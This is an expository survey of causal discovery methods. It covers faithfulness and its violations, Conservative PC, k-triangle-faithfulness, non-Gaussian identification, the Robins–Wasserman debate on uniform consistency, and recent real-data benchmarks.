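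Their other main example is about birth control pills, which can cause thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pills and thrombosis are independent, and the data look as if they were separate causes of pregnancy. The investigator can't detect the mistake from these data. If the investigator also measures blood flow, through which pregnancy causes thrombosis, the independences point to a chain from pills through pregnancy and blood flow to thrombosis. But such a chain would make pills and thrombosis dependent, and they are independent, so the investigator can detect that faithfulness is violated.

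The difference is that pills, pregnancy and thrombosis form a triangle in the first graph, each adjacent to the other two, and the second graph has no such triangle. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov assumption and a true graph with no superfluous arrows, every undetectable violation involves a cancellation in a triangle. Sparse graphs have fewer triangles and so fewer opportunities for undetectable errors.

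The practical result is an algorithm called Conservative PC. Suppose X affects Y and Y affects Z, each by 0.1, so that X and Z have a correlation of 0.01. With 780 observations, a search that finds the lines from X to Y and from Y to Z will usually judge X and Z independent. PC then wrongly points both arrows at Y. Conservative PC also tests X and Z with Y held fixed, and again finds them independent. No arrangement of arrows on these two lines can explain both results, so it returns "don't know".

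Conservative PC can get a direction wrong only by detecting a dependence that does not exist, and an investigator can limit the probability of such false alarms at any sample size, whatever the truth. PC can go wrong just by missing a weak dependence, and no sample size limits the probability of that error for every model. Zhang and Spirtes conclude that once the lines are right, Conservative PC's orientation of them is uniformly consistent under the Markov assumption alone. They also cite simulations by Joseph Ramsey in which Conservative PC was almost as fast as PC and significantly more accurate at moderate sample sizes, even though every model was faithful.

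### k-triangle-faithfulness

That leaves the lines themselves, which a search may delete wrongly. Spirtes and Zhang deal with this by restricting near-cancellation only in triangles. Let X, Y and Z be mutually adjacent, and let e(X, Z) be the direct effect between X and Z. For a fixed k > 0, they assume that

|ρ(X, Z | W)| ≥ k · |e(X, Z)|.

If X and Z both cause Y, this must hold for every set W that contains Y. Otherwise, it must hold for every W that does not contain Y. In both cases, the path through Y contributes to the dependence between X and Z, so it could cancel the direct effect.

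In the exercise example, the inequality for smoking and health is |c + 0.2| ≥ k|c|. With k = 0.1, it excludes values of c between about −0.22 and −0.18 but allows an effect of 0.001. In the example of unknown time order, the misleading model has an arrow of 0.31 between X₁ and X₄, but their partial correlation given X₃ is below 0.01, so any k of 0.05 or more rules the model out.

Allowing weak effects means that no search can be sure of finding every arrow. Spirtes and Zhang therefore ask for accurate estimates of the effects instead of a complete graph. Their procedure has four steps:

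1. Run a conservative search.
2. Check whether the graphs it leaves open satisfy the Markov assumption.
3. If any of them fails, return "Unknown" for every pair.
4. Otherwise, report an effect of zero for each pair without a line. Where the search has oriented every line at a variable, estimate the effects of its direct causes by regression. Return "Unknown" for the rest.

If the search has deleted a strong arrow, the graph cannot explain some of the remaining dependence, and step 2 detects this with enough data. If it has deleted a weak arrow, an estimate of zero is only slightly wrong. Spirtes and Zhang prove that the estimates are uniformly consistent for linear models with normal variables, provided that the number of variables is fixed and there are limits on how nearly the variables determine one another.

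The procedure is slower than PC and has to hold larger sets of variables fixed, which makes some of its tests less powerful. It can also be uninformative. If every variable is adjacent to every other and the investigator does not know the time order, the correct output is "Unknown" throughout.

Spirtes and Zhang say it is unclear whether their assumption is substantially more likely to hold than strong faithfulness. In the three-variable cube, I calculate that the inequality for X₁ and X₃ fails for about 2.5 percent of models when k = 0.1. Strong faithfulness with λ = 0.1, applied to the same correlation, excludes about 11 percent.

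 The two constants are on different scales, and a dense graph has many triangles, so this does not settle the matter for larger models.

The proof also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, and Spirtes and Zhang list allowing for them as an open problem. In the smoking example, extending the inequality to the unmeasured Z would be enough to bound the effect. With k = 0.1, a correlation below 0.01 would imply an effect below 0.1. But the investigator would then have to assume something about the strength of a confounder that nobody has identified.

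### Beyond linear models with normal variables

Wang and Spirtes (2021) extend the approach to nonlinear relationships and other distributions in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of non-Gaussian Causal Effects*. They measure the strength of an arrow from X to Y by the largest change in the distribution of Y when X changes and the other direct causes of Y stay fixed. They assume that, in a triangle, changing X shifts the distribution of Y by at least a fixed fraction of that strength. They also assume that there are no unmeasured confounders and that distributions change smoothly, since without smoothness no uniformly consistent test of conditional independence would exist.

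As printed, their condition applies to every pair of values of X, however close together. That is reasonable when X is categorical, but a smooth model with a continuous X can satisfy it only if the arrow has zero strength, because nearly equal values of X give nearly equal distributions of Y. The proof seems to require only that X and Y remain dependent on average, in proportion to the strength of the arrow, so a weaker condition would probably be enough.

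Shuyan Wang, whose master's thesis Glymour supervised, continued this work in a doctoral dissertation, *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023). Wang describes the generalised condition as weaker than strong faithfulness for normal variables, and treats unmeasured variables separately, using constraints other than conditional independence.

Some methods avoid assuming faithfulness by using information in the data beyond its independences. Zhang and Spirtes cite a 2006 result by Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showing that in a linear model with non-normal noise and no unmeasured confounders, the joint distribution determines the whole causal graph.

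A small example shows where the extra information comes from. Let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and has the same distribution. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and the remainder X − Y/2 depends on Y. It is always 0 when Y = 2, but −1 or 1 when Y = 0. Only the true direction, from X to Y, leaves an independent remainder, though both directions would if X and the noise were normal.

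This also works when effects cancel. If smoking's direct effect on health exactly cancels its indirect effect through exercise, the PC algorithm wrongly concludes that smoking and health both cause exercise. With non-normal noise, the part of exercise left unexplained by that graph would still depend on health, which exposes the error.

However, noise can be arbitrarily close to normal, just as a cancellation can be arbitrarily close to exact. When the noise is almost normal, the two causal directions produce almost the same data, even if the effect is large. So if a method always names a direction, no single sample size is enough for every non-normal distribution unless we also assume a minimum departure from normality.

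## Does the result make automated causal inference unreliable?

The theorems concern the worst case that the assumptions allow, however improbable. An investigator may care more about how often a search goes wrong in the systems people actually study. Robins and Wasserman were arguing with Glymour and Spirtes about this four years before the 2003 paper.

### The 1999 exchange

In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, published in a book that Glymour co-edited, Robins and Wasserman assumed faithfulness and asked what a Bayesian should conclude. A Bayesian gives each possible causal graph a prior probability before seeing the data and revises it afterwards.

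Suppose a study finds no correlation between smoking and disease. Perhaps smoking has no effect and there is no unmeasured confounder. But if there is a confounder, a correlation this close to zero is a coincidence whether smoking has an effect or not, so the data do not help us tell whether it does.

To put numbers on this, let q be the prior probability that there is neither an effect nor a confounder. Divide the rest equally between a confounder with an effect and a confounder without one, and suppose that in both cases every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely. If n observations then give a correlation of zero, they favour the first possibility by a factor of about 0.8√n, so

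P(smoking affects disease | data) ≈ ½(1 − q) / (0.8q√n + 1 − q).

| Observations | q = 1 in 10 | q = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.6% | 46% |
| 1 trillion | less than 0.001% | 0.6% |

An investigator with the first prior can rule out an effect at ordinary sample sizes, but with the second, a million observations hardly change the probability. Robins and Wasserman prove a general version: if the prior probability of no confounding is small enough relative to the sample size, the data never determine whether there is an effect. They think epidemiologists, economists and social scientists do believe this probability is small, because the world contains so many potential common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables. They conclude that observational studies can neither establish nor exclude small effects, and that even a fairly large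 association does not justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

Glymour, Spirtes and Thomas Richardson replied with "On the possibility of inferring causation from association without background knowledge". A 2003 paper Spirtes wrote with Robins and Wasserman sets out both priors. Under any fixed, smooth prior that gives the true graph a positive probability, the search methods converge on the truth, because the models that could mislead a study of size n become less and less probable as n grows. Robins and colleagues leave the choice of prior to subject-matter knowledge.

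The sceptical prior seems right for data on smoking and disease, but it concerns whether a confounder exists, and many confounders may be weak. If confounding contributes at most 0.05 to a correlation, a correlation of zero means the effect is at most 0.05. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about small effects.

Robins does not reject automated search altogether. According to *Follow-up on Robins' Talk ("A Bold Vision of Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy")*, a post on a Harvard blog, he presented an algorithm that he said could in some circumstances find the causal process relating five variables without outside information. His scenario involved trillions of independent experiments.

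### Glymour's view of consistency

In his 2009 *Handbook* chapter, Glymour notes, without naming the 2003 paper, that some statisticians accept only uniformly consistent estimators, "a requirement that sometimes excludes all possible estimators". He adds that such disputes matter little to Bayesians, who might ask only that the expected error tend to zero.

In *The Theory of Search Is the Economics of Discovery*, a comment on the econometrician David Hendry, Glymour lists what one should want to know about any search method. The list includes what the method searches for, which errors matter most, whether the method is pointwise or uniformly consistent under stated assumptions, how it behaves on finite samples, and how wrong it can be if its assumptions fail. Where mathematics cannot show how a method behaves on finite samples, he asks for simulations that "explore the bounds of failure,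 not just easy cases". He wants to know whether a method is uniformly consistent, but he does not make that a condition for using it.

The same comment describes William Herschel's discovery of Uranus in 1781. Herschel first recorded the object as a nebulous star or perhaps a comet. When it moved, he concluded that it was a comet, because astronomers had seen many comets and nobody had discovered a planet. Glymour considers the search rational even though Herschel's conclusion was wrong.

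Glymour also accepts that a program cannot replace knowledge of a field. In the *Handbook* he imagines a list of exam scores with improbable runs of similar marks. Someone who knows that the list follows the seating order would take the runs as evidence of cheating, but a computer would not. He does not think this prevents automated search from helping.

### How often PC misses an effect

The 1993 book contains simulations of the kind Glymour asks for. Spirtes and colleagues took a textbook data set on 19 rats, which records body weight, liver weight, dose of a drug and the amount of the drug later found in the liver. PC's output showed no effect of the other three variables on the amount in the liver, which is supposedly the right answer. They then simulated 100 samples from each of several models to see how often PC would be wrong.

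When nothing affected the amount of drug, PC drew a false line in 4 of 100 samples of size 19. When body weight affected it with a coefficient of 0.228, PC missed the effect in 55 percent of samples of size 1,000, but with a coefficient of 1 it missed the effect in 2 percent. They say that such simulations are easy and that users should run them. Unlike a uniform guarantee, though, a simulation covers only the models that someone thinks of trying.

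### Spartina in the greenhouse

The marsh grass study, in which PC connected growth directly only to acidity, can be compared with an experiment. Linthurst took five samples at each of nine sites for a 1979 thesis. Two stepwise regressions on these data picked magnesium, calcium and copper as well as acidity. But for every other variable except magnesium, the correlation with growth was undetectable or became so when acidity was held fixed.

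Spirtes and colleagues also argue that no unmeasured confounder explains the link between acidity and growth. They rely on the inference that Theorem 2 covers. With acidity held fixed, they found no correlation between growth and anything that affects acidity. But 45 samples give only weak evidence that no such correlation exists. Even if the samples are independent, a test would miss a partial correlation of 0.3 about half the time. If samples from the same site are so alike that each site counts only once, the tests have good power only for correlations above about 0.8.

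In the greenhouse, Linthurst varied acidity (pH 4, 6 and 8), salinity and aeration. Aeration made no difference. Only the effect of salinity at pH 6 conflicted with PC's result. Spirtes and colleagues point out that only four of the field samples were within half a unit of pH 6, and that nearly all the field samples had a salinity of around 30 parts per thousand. The field data therefore contained little information about the conditions in which salt matters. PC's result agrees well with the experiment within the range the field data covered.

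The experiment tested only two of the 14 candidates, acidity and salinity, so it doesn't show whether PC was right to reject copper, potassium and the other ten. Linthurst also finished the thesis years before PC existed, so PC's output matched a result already on record rather than forecasting it.

The survey also describes a real forecast. In 2002 a search on data from an online course at Carnegie Mellon suggested that students would get better grades if they printed less of the text and did more of the interactive exercises. In 2003 the students were advised to do this and largely followed the advice, and a new search returned the graph expected after such an intervention. But there was no control group, and a matching graph is weaker evidence than a rise in grades would be.

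PC can also be plainly wrong. Its graph for data on 398 cars showed fuel economy causing weight and horsepower. A variant that allows for nonlinear relationships reversed the arrows. Anyone who knows cars can see PC's mistake, but a similar one in an unfamiliar field might go unnoticed.

### Conclusions that reverse

Herschel changed his mind once, when the object moved, but a causal search may have to change its conclusion many times. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012), in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification*, prove this for every consistent method if the true model could be any linear model with normally distributed variables or any model with categorical variables.

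For example, let Y affect X by 0.5, and let A affect Y by 0.4 and X by −0.19. A fourth variable, B, affects X by 0.003. X has no effect on Y. The correlation between A and X is only 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.19 = 0.01. As the sample grows, PC will usually go through these stages:

1. With a few thousand observations, A and X seem independent, and B seems unrelated to anything. Y sits between A and X, so PC points both arrows at Y and concludes that X causes Y, with an effect of about 0.42.
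2. With about 78,500, the dependence between A and X becomes detectable. A, X and Y now form a triangle, and PC withdraws its conclusion about direction.
3. With about 870,000, B's effect on X becomes detectable. B and Y are independent, so PC points both arrows at X and concludes that Y causes X.

Conservative PC would make the same initial mistake, because A and X are clearly dependent when Y is held fixed, just as they would be if both caused Y.

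The proof applies the same idea to every consistent method. For any model in which X causes Y, and any sample size at which the method very probably finds this, there is a model with the opposite arrow so similar that the method gives almost the same answers at that sample size. If that second model is true, the method will first indicate that X causes Y and later, because it is consistent, that Y causes X. Each further variable with a weak enough effect allows another reversal. This can happen however strong the link between X and Y is, whereas in a randomised experiment an effect that a large sample fails to reveal is probably too small to matter.

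Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also tested four algorithms (PC, Conservative PC, FCI and GES) on data simulated from a single model, with 100 samples at each sample size. All four reversed their conclusion about one arrow, although GES, which looks for the graph with the best score, did so fully only after a small change to the model. PC and FCI also made an unnecessary reversal at around 10,000 observations. In about a third of samples, PC missed a dependence and oriented an arrow based on that one result. Conservative PC and GES avoided this.

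Kelly and Mayo-Wilson propose to judge consistent methods by how rarely they retract a conclusion. They cite a theorem that the methods with the fewest retractions are those that prefer graphs with fewer edges. An extra edge implies a dependence that may never appear, and if it doesn't, the method must eventually retract the edge. They thank Glymour for detailed criticisms, which does not mean that he agreed. Their standard is a reason to prefer Conservative PC to PC, but it does not help the investigator in the example above, who has 5,000 observations and cannot tell that a reversal is still to come.

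### Doing as well as possible

Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, treats uniform consistency as an unachievable ideal and asks what to aim for instead. Lin describes two models that imply exactly the same data. Forcing Y to be 0 raises the probability that Z is 0 from 30 to 62.5 percent in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second, so no method can be reliable in both. The usual methods give up reliability in the first model, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

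The usual justification for assuming faithfulness is that unfaithful models have measure zero. Lin objects that many other assumptions also exclude only a negligible set of models. For example, one could rule out the second model and every unfaithful model except the first.

Lin answers that a method should converge on the truth in the best way the problem allows. In the three-variable example, the best of the nine grades Lin compares requires convergence almost everywhere, on a set of models that no method could enlarge. It also requires, roughly, that one sample size be enough for all models that are close to the true one and share its graph. Lin proves that a method that achieves this cannot converge on the truth for any unfaithful model. This justifies acting as if faithfulness were true, without requiring anyone to believe it.

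Lin's argument supports a choice of method, but an investigator cannot use it to judge how far to trust a particular result, because the required sample size still depends on the unknown truth.

### Tests from 2026

*Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) compares search methods on data from 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. The task was to identify which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts. Accounting experts had labelled 222 pairs as direct and 429 as not direct. A score of 0.5 means a method ranks direct pairs above the others no more often than chance.

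Among pairs with the same action, the search methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and a simple correlation over time scored 0.82. Part of that gap exists because some items respond to many kinds of action. Among pairs with the same item, the simple correlation scored 0.64 and the best search method scored 0.58. The experts' judgments are an imperfect standard, since all three experts agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

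Jonnalagedda and colleagues attribute much of the failure to rare events. An action has to occur about 750 times to give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and 40 of the 71 actions occurred less often than that. This is ordinary low statistical power, which would cause trouble even if no effects nearly cancelled.

More data may not help much if the method has other limits. *CasualSynth* (2026) ran the PC algorithm on simulated data from ALARM, a standard test network. Increasing the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 only reduced the number of wrong or missing edges from 12 to 9. The remaining errors involved variables that nearly determined one another, or variables with more direct causes than PC could hold fixed at once.

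*CausalArena* (2026) included data from experiments on cell-signalling proteins and on a laboratory light tunnel and wind tunnel. The methods that did best on synthetic data did not do best on real data, so success in simulations is a poor guide to which method to use. Adding the experimental data improved four methods, made little difference to two and made one worse.

Experiments can supply information that no amount of observation can. In a simulation in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026), 1,800 extra records from interventions recovered the true graph, while the same number of extra observations left six edges without a direction. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) gives explicit finite-sample guarantees for the whole graph, but only with interventions and in systems that work like a chain reaction.

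### Advice for observational studies

Robins and colleagues suggest three strategies for cases where an experiment is impossible, and call each controversial. The standard epidemiological advice is to measure as many confounders as possible. But researchers can never be sure they have found them all, and holding the wrong variable fixed can create bias, just as holding the state of the engine fixed makes battery and fuel dependent. Glymour similarly criticizes the common rule of adjusting for anything associated with both the supposed cause and the effect.

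Another strategy is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the answer changes with the strength of possible confounding. In the linear smoking example, the effect is the correlation minus ac. If the correlation is 0.3 and the confounder affects neither variable by more than 0.3, the effect of smoking lies between 0.21 and 0.39. If the limit is 0.6, the range is −0.06 to 0.66, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Apart from sampling error, these ranges are valid for every model within the limit, but more data will not narrow them. The investigator has to justify the limit from knowledge of the subject.

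The remaining strategy is to keep using search methods that satisfy only a weaker kind of consistency. This is easiest to defend when the aim is to challenge an existing conclusion. For example, the sociologists Timberlake and Williams used regression on data from 72 countries to argue that foreign investment promotes dictatorship. Spirtes and colleagues ran PC on the same variables and found graphs that fit the data well, in which any effect of investment on dictatorship is negative. Because the sample is small, they do not consider these graphs well supported, only at least as well supported as the regression model.
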